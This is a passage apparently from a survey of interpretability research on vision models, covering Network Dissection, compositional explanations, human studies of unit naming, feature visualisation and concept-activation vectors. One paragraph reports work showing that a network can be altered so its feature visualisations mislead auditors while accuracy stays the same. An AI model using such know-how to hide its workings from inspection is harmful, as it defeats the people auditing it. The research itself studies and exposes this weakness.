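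The tight crops help large parts too. Filters in AlexNet's first layer respond to edges and colours, yet with the regressor the best of them scored 73.0% for the body of a bottle, 48.7% for a horse's torso and 43.1% for a cow's. A torso takes up a similar part of the crop in most photographs, so the regressor can probably learn where to put the box from almost any peak. An AP above 30% is therefore weak evidence that the network represents these parts. The evidence is stronger for the cat's head, where AP rises from 16.8% in the first layer to 59.1% in the fifth.

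Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also propose a more interesting explanation, which is that the network learns the parts it needs. They blacked out each part in turn and recorded how far the object's score fell. This fall had a correlation of 0.65 with AP. However, it had an even higher correlation with size (0.87), presumably because blacking out a large part removes more of the image. The standard formula for the correlation between the fall and AP among parts of equal size gives

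(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12

so most of the apparent link could be due to size. Better support comes from the exceptions. Bicycle wheels and human heads take up only about a fifth of the object but reach an AP of around 60%, and both are very useful for recognising the object. The training task matters as well: a copy of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes averaged 18.1%, against 24.2% for the one trained on objects.

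For cats, the head was very important to the label and the torso much less so. One suggested reason is that photographs of pets are often close-ups that leave out the body. If so, a "cat" subnetwork might rely little on tails because its training photographs seldom showed them.

### The filters that matter for one label

PASCAL-Part leaves many parts unlabelled, such as the door handles of cars. To find out how many filters respond to any part at all, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had two expert annotators look at the ten strongest responses of each filter for each class. The annotators named a concept if at least seven of the ten highlighted the same thing.

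On average, 7% of the filters (about 18 of 256) matched a part of the given class. Another 3% matched backgrounds such as grass, and 10% matched something else, such as a colour or a fragment of a part. Most filters matched nothing the annotators could identify. One filter responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws.

By this test, 59 of the annotated parts emerged instead of 34. The test is easier because it uses only the strongest responses and ignores false alarms. Still, some parts passed the AP test but failed this one, including four animal torsos and the bottle's body. The paper attributes this to people preferring more specific names, like "belly", but the same result would be expected if the regressor was mostly responsible for those parts passing the AP test.

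They then switched off one filter at a time and measured the fall in the score of the correct class. Only about 9 filters per class had a clearly larger effect than the rest. Switching off these 9 together lowered the average score by 48.6 from 69.2, whereas switching off the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. About 40% of these influential filters matched a part of the object, 30% matched other things, mostly fragments or groups of parts, 4% matched backgrounds, and 18% matched nothing.

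This is some of the best evidence for the idea of a cat subnetwork made of cat parts. The 9 filters are in effect a small subnetwork for one label, and part filters are almost six times as common among them as in the whole layer. In the cat class, most of them respond to regions of the head. But more than half of the 9 are not part filters. Also, if a class has 18 part filters and only about 4 are among the 9, the other 14 or so each have little effect on the label. And a filter that responds to wheels, legs and paws could matter for "cat" because of some property that all three share.

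### Network Dissection

A year later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the same idea in *Network Dissection* and applied it to a much larger vocabulary. They merged several annotated collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

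For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above that level. It then computes one IoU for each label by dividing the total intersection across all relevant images by the total union. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

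To check the labels, raters looked at 15 images for each unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of them. Some of the phrases came from the method and others from people. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, break down the results for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The counts cover the units for which raters had confirmed a human description:

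| Layer | Interpretable units | Part units | Object units | Texture units | Automatic labels accepted | Human labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 0 | 22 | 53 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 13 | 109 | 64 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 17 | 127 | 72 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 16 | 114 | 23 | 71% | 91% |

As LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected, parts and objects appear mainly in the later layers. But there are far more object units than part units, even in the third layer, so the network does not seem to move neatly from textures to parts to whole objects. This may be partly because the network classified scenes, for which a bed or a table is more useful than a paw. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for part units in the last layer, compared with 88% of the human labels.

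Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match human concepts better than mixtures of units do. A layer with 256 units describes each position by 256 numbers, and one can replace these with 256 mixtures of them without losing information. For example, suppose one unit measures tails (t) and another measures fur (f). Two new units could measure (t + f)/√2 and (t − f)/√2. A later layer could still recover t and f exactly, even though neither new unit would measure tails alone.

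They applied a random change of this kind, called a rotation, to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above and reached almost the same accuracy with the rotated layer (51.7%) as with the original (51.9%). The information was still usable, but it no longer lined up with single units. Training must therefore align units with concepts to some degree, since random mixtures of units would otherwise match just as many concepts.

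The rotation is also a useful control for the cat question. A fifth of the matches remained even when every unit was a random mixture, so a unit can pass the test without being the network's own representation of a concept.

### Is the cut-off too low?

Freiesleben (2023) objects in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that an IoU of 0.04 is a surprisingly low threshold, and that the paper introducing it gives no reason for the choice. Even the best examples reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of the units match any concept, and about a quarter of the concepts match at least one unit. As many as 37 units match "airplane", which does not suggest one unit per concept.

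A unit can reach the 0.04 threshold with very little overlap. In the tail example, if the tail covers 400 pixels and the unit's active region covers 500, an overlap of 35 pixels is enough, since 35/865 is just over 0.04. The unit would miss 91% of the tail, and 93% of its active region would lie outside the tail.

Bau and colleagues say that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This is a good defence of their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that a unit with an IoU of 0.05 is a tail detector.

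There are two things to say for the method, though. One is that 0.04 is well above chance. If a unit fires on a share u of the pixels, a concept covers a share c, and the two are unrelated, the expected IoU is

uc / (u + c − uc)

which is never more than u. The method sets u at about 0.005, so the cut-off is about eight times what an unrelated unit would score on average. (The best of 1,197 labels will do somewhat better by luck, especially if some labels are rare.)

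The activation threshold also limits how high the IoU can go. If cats cover 5% of the pixels and a unit fires on 0.5%, then even a unit that fires only on cats scores at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.10. A low IoU can therefore come from a unit that fires only on cats but covers a small part of each one, or from a unit that fires mostly on other things. The share of the active region that lies on the concept would be a more informative measure of selectivity.

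Raising u doesn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold this way, a unit for horses and a unit for paintings both matched "brown" best. The units' original labels describe only the strongest 0.5% of their activations, but weaker activations also reach the next layer and can affect the network's output label.

### Combining several concepts

A single label is often too simple to describe a unit. Olah and colleagues' unit for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs would score poorly on each label alone, because most of its activity would fall outside the matching outlines. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to search for logical combinations of labels, such as "cat face OR car front OR cat leg".

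Their search starts with single labels and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then tries adding another label to each with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten new formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats. In one example, "water" has an IoU of 0.14 with a unit, "water OR river" has 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has 0.16. Network Dissection labels another unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten labels reaches 0.17 and shows that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

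They applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Some rise is inevitable, since a search that allows longer formulas can still keep a short one. Measuring how much the same search raises the score of a rotated or scrambled unit would help show how much of the rise reflects real structure.

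Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic, such as one whose formula was "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". This required human judgment because the formula alone did not always show whether a unit was polysemantic. The photographs showed that one unit with the seemingly arbitrary formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. Similarly, "cat face OR dog face OR fox face" would describe a single concept despite its three terms.

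La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, remove the need for human outlines by using a segmentation model that can outline any concept a user names in words. They also look at weaker activations by dividing each unit's activity into five ranges. For the strongest range, their formulas shared only 56% of their concepts with formulas based on human outlines. Some of the disagreements are harmless, like "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same object.

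The choice of vocabulary can also determine whether a unit looks like a part detector. In a network that identifies bird species, La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit that matched certain species and colours when the vocabulary included them, but matched bird parts when it included only parts. If the vocabulary contains only "tail", "ear" and "paw", the best match will be a body part, even if "ginger cat" would fit the unit better. The vocabulary should therefore include plausible alternatives to the concept being tested.

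### Connecting units into circuits

All of these methods label units one at a time. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu use WordNet's hierarchy of nouns to try to identify connected subnetworks from labelled units.

They first use it to create outlines that annotators did not draw. Since cats and dogs are animals, the outline of "animal" in an image is the union of the outlines of its cats, dogs and other animals. This raised the number of object concepts they could test from 672 to 1,177. They also propose replacing IoU with the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit is active. In the tail example this is 200/400, or 0.5. The measure suits polysemantic units because the score does not fall when a unit also responds to something else, but this means it cannot show selectivity.

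They then link a unit in one layer to a unit in a later layer if WordNet rates their concepts as similar, and call each connected group a circuit. In AlexNet, one circuit contained 27 units that matched six clothing-related concepts. Removing this circuit reduced accuracy most for clothing stores, by 8 percentage points, compared with 5 points when they removed only the units that matched "jersey". The difference partly reflects the number of units removed, so removing 27 random units would have been a better control.

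They also tested whether the links are real, this time using directions trained to match each concept instead of single units. For each link, they calculated how often a small increase along the earlier direction would raise the later one in places showing that later direction's concept, then subtracted 0.5. The published values for links between animal concepts in neighbouring layers of ResNet-18 ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, while the average for randomly chosen concepts was zero. This is good evidence that the related directions influence each other. However, the concepts include "animal", "vertebrate" and "placental", which must have nearly the same outlines in most photographs, so the links may connect several versions of one animal detector.

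The main limitation for the cat question is that WordNet's hierarchy of kinds connects "cat" with "feline" and "animal", while a circuit that assembles a cat from its parts would have to connect "cat" with "tail" and "paw". WordNet also records which things are parts of others, so one could run the same procedure on those links, using the part labels in Broden.

### Parts in vision transformers

Most current image models are not convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between patches in every layer. It is therefore natural to compare an outlined tail with a group of patches.

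Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, used PASCAL's outlines to test models that combine a vision transformer with a language model. Their images included 100 of cats, with nine kinds of part: ear, eye, head, leg, neck, nose, paw, tail and torso. For each patch on a tail, they used the language model's own output step to rank all the words in its vocabulary by how well they fit the patch, and noted the position of "tail". They converted the rank to a score:

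score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

With 32,000 words, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place. The models averaged around 0.8 or higher, a much more encouraging result than AlexNet's.

However, the test is easier because it keeps only the best patch in each part and looks up only the names of parts that are present. If every patch on a cat had "ear", "tail" and "paw" among its top ten words, the scores would be excellent, even though the words wouldn't distinguish a tail from an ear. So the result supports the claim that a part's name appears among the top words for at least one patch in that part, but it doesn't test whether the name is specific to that part.

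Takishita and colleagues also blocked attention between a part's patches and the rest of the image. When they did this throughout the model, the scores fell sharply for most parts. The models therefore recognise a tail largely from its surroundings, which is reasonable because a close-up of a tail might just look like fur. But this means a "tail" patch may partly encode "thin thing attached to a cat", and the model could have recognised the cat before the tail, whereas a subnetwork that builds a cat from its parts would recognise the tail first.

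Dividing images into patches makes the outlines of parts harder to match. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, studied more than 26,000 patches from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Patches that lay across the boundary between two parts had less distinct representations, which blurred the parts found by grouping similar patches. Most patches on a thin tail touch a boundary, so a tail should be blurred more than a head. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) argues that nothing in a standard vision transformer groups patches into coherent parts, and proposes a modified architecture in which such groups can emerge.

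In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) look for parts in an existing transformer classifier without using outlines. For each label, they learn a few groups of similar patches and a scorecard that awards points when a group covers enough of the image. Across 20 ImageNet classes, the scorecards reproduced the classifier's yes-or-no decisions with a balanced accuracy of 98.4%. For "school bus", five of the six groups seem to be roof signs and lights, windows, yellow panels, wheels and dark glass, and the sixth is the road under the bus. For "beagle", when the groups are compared with annotated parts, several fall on the head, so a group need not correspond to one part.

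These groups come close to the list of parts one would hope to find, and the whole decision rule is visible. But most of the rejected images were easy to reject. When the alternatives were the five most similar classes according to the classifier, agreement for "beagle" fell to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. A few recognisable parts can distinguish a beagle from a teapot, but something else must distinguish it from the most similar classes. Tredowicz and colleagues also state that their results don't show that the scorecard recovers how the classifier reaches its decision.

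### Where outlines run out

A comparison with annotations can find only the concepts that someone has annotated. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is so specific that a unit that detects it would score badly on "chair". Units for such concepts would get low scores, just as units with no meaning would.

Fur is harder still, because it is a texture with no clear outline. The nine cat parts in Takishita and colleagues' test do not include it. An outline of a cat's fur would be almost the same as the outline of the cat, so IoU could not distinguish a fur unit from a cat unit. Broden applies each texture label to a whole image instead of outlining the texture, but then a unit that is active on a tenth of the image can have an IoU of at most 0.1 with the label. This may be one reason raters accepted only 39% of the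 automatic labels for texture units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 96% of the human labels. A better test for fur would use images that separate it from cats, such as images of hairless cats and fur rugs.

Finally, overlap with a concept is not evidence that the network uses it. Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it also plays that concept's role in the prediction. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird classifier on Ade20K, a collection of everyday scenes, "pool table" matched the strongest activations with an IoU of 0.328, eight times Network Dissection's cut-off. Pool tables don't belong in a collection of bird photographs, so those activations must play some other role, if any, when the classifier identifies a bird.

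## Asking people what a unit responds to

A person can judge a unit without annotated outlines by looking at the images that activate it and naming what they have in common. But people also find patterns where there are none, so their judgement needs testing. One test is whether a person who has studied a unit can predict its response to a new image.

### Real photographs and synthetic images

The simplest images to show people are real photographs. An experimenter runs a large collection through the network, records the unit's activation for each photograph, and keeps those with the highest values. For a channel, the experimenter usually averages the activation map before comparing photographs.

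The alternative is feature visualisation, which creates an image from scratch. An algorithm starts with random noise, calculates how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

new pixel value = old value + step size × (change in activation per unit change in the pixel)

This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. After many repetitions, the image activates the unit very strongly. Olah and colleagues used this technique on their polysemantic unit. Without constraints, the images tend to look like noise, so researchers add constraints such as shifting and rotating the image between steps. They also reward variety when they want several images for the same unit.

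The argument for synthetic images is that photographs often show several features together. Cats' tails nearly always appear with cats, so a unit's top photographs may not show whether it responds to the tail or the whole animal. A synthetic image only needs to contain whatever raises the unit's activation. However, researchers chose the constraints on these images partly to make them look better to people, which could make them less faithful to the network.

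### Which image activates the unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared natural images with feature visualizations in a controlled experiment. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. They then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

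In the first experiment, 10 participants who knew about such networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no examples. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 participants judged 80 channels and chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experts did no better than novices. It also made little difference whether the researchers had picked the channels at random or for being easy to interpret, which is some reassurance that published examples aren't just the best cases.

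These results are close to an upper limit, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a greyish square of average colour covering a different region. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. This is closer to what the cat question requires, because someone who knows that a unit responds to tails should know that covering the tail lowers the activation more than covering the head.

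The study recruited 323 people online. Accuracy was 60% with no examples, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, including real photographs. The examples added only about 7 percentage points. The online setting is unlikely to explain this small gain, because the researchers repeated their earlier comparison online and again found photographs more helpful than synthetic images. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring an explanation's usefulness this way, as accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it.

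### Newer models and less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that larger networks were no easier to interpret, even though they have more units and so could keep separate concepts apart. They tested nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, using Borowski's task to collect more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from over 1,900 people. Accuracy with real photographs was around 80% for all the models, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old.

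They then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Such a photograph would still activate the unit more strongly than all but about 500 in a collection of 50,000. Accuracy nevertheless fell sharply with real examples, and to nearly 50% with synthetic ones. So what people learn from the top nine images applies mainly to other images near the top. Zhou and colleagues' test with a looser threshold suggested the same thing.

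Some of the 80% may not come from understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the photograph that looked more like the weakly activating examples. The original scores were 83% and 80%, so the transformer exceeded its new baseline by more than 26 points and ResNet-50 by 23. Comparing the original scores with 50% would have wrongly ranked ResNet-50 higher.

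### Replacing the participants

Human experiments are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. They used DreamSim, a program trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph, they calculated

Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

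The probability of choosing correctly is then

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ is the value for the photograph that really activates the unit, Δ₋ is the value for the other one, α is a constant fitted to human data, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs.

Across units, these scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy. With only about 30 human responses per unit, noise would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The averages for whole models correlated at 0.98. The researchers then used the score to select the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks. As predicted, 236 new participants did better on the easy units and worse on the hard ones.

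They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (correlation of about −0.5). *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) similarly computes separate measures of how clear a unit's examples are and how many distinct meanings they contain, and compares these measures with people's judgements.

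As a control, the researchers also computed the automated score for a ResNet-50 with random weights, which scored above chance. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour. If a random unit responds to blue, its top photographs will all be blue, and people can easily pick out the bluer of two new ones. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with ones that are harder for people to understand. If so, a high score may be a better sign that a unit is simple than that it matches a concept like "tail".

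### Predicting a response without knowing the concept

The program that matches people's performance only compares how images look, without naming anything. People may do the same, since Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had chosen the right image, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

Even a participant who has a name for what a unit detects can predict its responses well when that name is wrong. Suppose we use the invented cat unit that fires on both tails and ropes, and the same 1,000 photographs. We repeatedly show participants one photograph that activates the unit and one that does not, and ask which activates it. One participant thinks the unit detects tails, and another thinks it detects tails or ropes. Each picks the photograph that fits their description, and guesses if both or neither do.

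| Participant's description | Correct, without the rope photographs | Correct, with the rope photographs |
|---|---|---|
| "Tail" | 92% | 74% |
| "Tail or rope" | 92% | 94% |

Without ropes, the two descriptions make the same predictions, so the test cannot tell them apart. If every pair contained a cat and a pizza, "furry animal" would predict the responses just as well. Conversely, if a unit responded only to striped tails, "tail" would be close to the right name but would give wrong predictions for black cats.

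Testing the name therefore requires images that fit one plausible name but not another. A tailless Manx cat next to a piece of rope would separate "cat" from "long thin thing", and a hairless cat next to a fur rug would separate "cat" from "fur". Of the experiments above, the task with covered regions comes closest, because people had to choose between regions of a single photograph. Their accuracy was only 67%.

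### Do different people give the same name?

If a unit represents a concept that people share, independent observers should describe it similarly. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues tested this on a bird classifier in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They first trained a small extra network that compressed 4,096 of the classifier's features into five for each species, with almost no change in accuracy. Five annotators then looked at heat maps showing where these features were active in photographs of 12 species. They sorted the maps into groups and named each group.

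For most species, the annotators left 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, and they largely agreed on which ones. To compare two annotators, the researchers paired the annotators' groups by the maps they contained, regardless of name. Of the maps that both had named, 78% fell into groups that matched one to one. The figure rose to 91% if one annotator's group could match several of the other's, as when one used "wing" for what the other had divided into "open wing" and "body".

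Hamidi-Haines and colleagues' annotators mostly recognised the same things in the heat maps, but they named them less consistently. One annotator's "eye" group, for example, partly matched another's "head and wing" group. A single feature also often covered more than one concept. Depending on the annotator, only 48% to 58% of a feature's named maps belonged to its most common concept.

Raw agreement can also be misleading when one answer is very common. Barez and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

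κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people label units as "animal part" or "other", and each says "animal part" 90% of the time. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the units even if they answered at random at that rate. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is only 0.17.

Colin and colleagues ran the largest recent study of naming. They replaced the choice between two images with two open tasks so that participants couldn't guess by elimination. In one, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought a feature was active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The features came from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each of 559 photographs, the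 researchers chose the three features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction.

The study tested six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The supervised models had learned from labelled photographs, the two DINO models from photographs alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from photographs with captions.

| Model | Pointing score (chance is 50) | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
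|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

A program computes the similarity score by comparing the meanings of sentences, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the participants agreed. The ranking is more informative. All four newer models scored below the supervised model of the same size on both tasks, which fits the earlier finding that gains in accuracy have not made networks easier to interpret. Models whose features were active in small, concentrated areas tended to score higher.

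Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model on which they pointed least accurately and agreed least. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but this result is a reason not to trust a name just because it seems obvious. One remedy is to have people test the names they come up with. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants worked out what a feature responded to and then predicted how strongly it would respond in each of 16 patches of new images. The experiment covered only two features, one for bare branches and one for water, and still took 25 minutes on average.

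### Patterns that disappear on another dataset

Agreement also fails to catch mistakes that everyone makes, such as calling the tail-and-rope unit a tail detector because the photographs contain no ropes.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. One neuron in BERT's last layer seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three sources of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

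To see how common this was, the researchers collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
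| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, passed the test as often as real neurons did. The neurons also averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four sources. So a recognisable theme among the top examples is very weak evidence that a neuron represents that theme.

Part of the explanation is that BERT turns each sentence into a point in a 768-dimensional space and places similar sentences near one another. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together, and therefore similar. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction have a different theme in each source.

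Some patterns appeared in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 13.4% of neuron-word pairs in the novels, 11.3% in the Wikipedia passages, and 3.0% in both. The overlap is about twice the 1.5% expected if the two were unrelated. BERT therefore has some directions with a consistent meaning, but most patterns found in one source do not extend to the other.

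It isn't clear how far this applies to image classifiers. Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of units matched far fewer annotated concepts than real units did, so the images may be less misleading than BERT's sentences. But matching a concept's outline is a stricter test than finding a theme in ten examples. Most of the vision experiments in this section also took both their examples and their test photographs from ImageNet. A participant misled by the illusion could still score well, because the test photographs would have the same gaps as the examples. Repeating the task with photographs from a different collection would be a simple way to check for this.

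### Images that the network processes differently

Synthetic images don't depend on what a collection contains, but they can be manipulated. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified InceptionV1 so that its output units responded to photographs much as before while their visualisations showed something unrelated. The model's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly identical visualisations with no change in accuracy. A company that wanted to hide what its model does could badly mislead an auditor who relied on these images.

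Most networks have not been altered to deceive anyone, so a second experiment is more relevant to the cat question. Geirhos and colleagues started from output units whose class is known, such as the one for "cat". If a visualisation of this unit captures what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as a cat photograph, including any that respond to paws. They measured this in each layer of an unmodified InceptionV1 with a score equivalent to

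(v − d) / (s − d)

Here s is the correlation between the activations for two photographs of the same class, d is the correlation for photographs of different classes, and v is the correlation between a photograph and the visualisation of its class. If s were 0.6, d were 0.4 and v were 0.42, the score would be 0.1, meaning that the visualisation would be hardly more similar to a photograph of its class than a photograph of another class is.

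The score was close to zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The visualisation therefore activates the "cat" output largely through different processing from a photograph of a cat, and paw-like shapes in it would not show that the network uses paws to recognise cats in photographs. The experiment covered one visualisation method and only the output units, so it does not show how well visualisations of earlier units would do.

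Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Suppose a unit's activation can be anything from 0 to 10. Someone who always guesses 5 will never be wrong by more than 5. For an arbitrary neural network, knowing the images with the highest and lowest activations cannot guarantee a smaller maximum error, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently in between. This is the worst case, and real units are evidently more predictable, since Borowski's participants reached 82% with synthetic images. But the limit is consistent with the drop to near chance when the test photographs were slightly less extreme.

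Researchers have since produced visualisations that people find easier to understand. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 174 people in which a method called MACO helped participants predict the responses of output units better than the older method did. *VITAL* (2025) asked 58 people to describe synthetic images without telling them the label, and the median similarity score of their descriptions was over 0.2 higher with its new method. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated images for 100 autoencoder features without knowing which method had made them, and all six preferred the newest method to MACO.

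Clearer images make a unit easier to name, but a rater who sees only the image cannot tell whether the network processes it as it would a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their comparison on every new method, and using visualisations to suggest what a unit might detect, not to confirm it.

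## Concept directions and automatically discovered concepts

Most of the tests so far look at one unit at a time, so they can miss a concept that the network spreads over many units. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tried combinations of filters and found no good one for cat tails, but they only switched each filter on or off. A weighted mixture might do better. To find such mixtures, researchers either start with a concept and search for the mixture that fits it best, or let an algorithm find recurring patterns and name them afterwards.

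### A direction for fur

A layer's n activations for a photograph define a point in n-dimensional space. If photographs with fur lie mostly on one side of this space and photographs without fur on the other, some direction leads from "no fur" to "fur".

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known way to find and use such a direction, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The experimenter collects photographs that show the concept (30 were enough in some cases) and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using the layer's activations. The classifier gives each unit a weight, and the list of weights, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction v. This vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the concept side.

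This classifier is a linear probe, so its accuracy on new photographs is evidence of presence. For evidence of use, Kim and colleagues calculate how the "cat" output would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v. For a photograph x, the rate of change is

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h(x) lists how fast the "cat" output rises with each unit's activation. The TCAV score is the share of cat photographs for which this rate is positive:

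TCAV = (number of cat photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of cat photographs)

Suppose the layer has two units and the fur direction is (0.8, 0.6). For one cat photograph, the "cat" output rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. Then S = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, so a step toward fur raises the output. For another photograph the rates are 0.5 and −1, so S = −0.2. If S is positive for 150 of 200 cat photographs, the TCAV score is 0.75.

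The score depends on the sign of S but not its size. If the 150 positive values were all 0.01 and the 50 negative values all −2, the score would still be 0.75, although a step toward fur would lower the output on average. If the output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, as it is for the last layer before the output, ∇h is the same for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

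Many of the results agree with common sense. In two widely used ImageNet classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". Arms mattered for "dumbbell", presumably because people in the photographs were holding the dumbbells.

### Testing against random photographs

Any two sets of photographs will produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photographs each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the score expected if the direction raised the output as often as it lowered it. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for "zebra" but failed the test.

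With 500 runs, though, the test can detect very small effects. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then

t = (0.52 − 0.5) / (0.1 / √500) ≈ 4.5

which is highly significant, even though the direction raises the output for barely more than half of the cats. The runs also share the same fur photographs, so they can't show whether a different set would give the same result. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to the concept photographs can shift the scores substantially. *α-TCAV* (2026) accordingly analyses the direction as a random quantity that depends on both samples.

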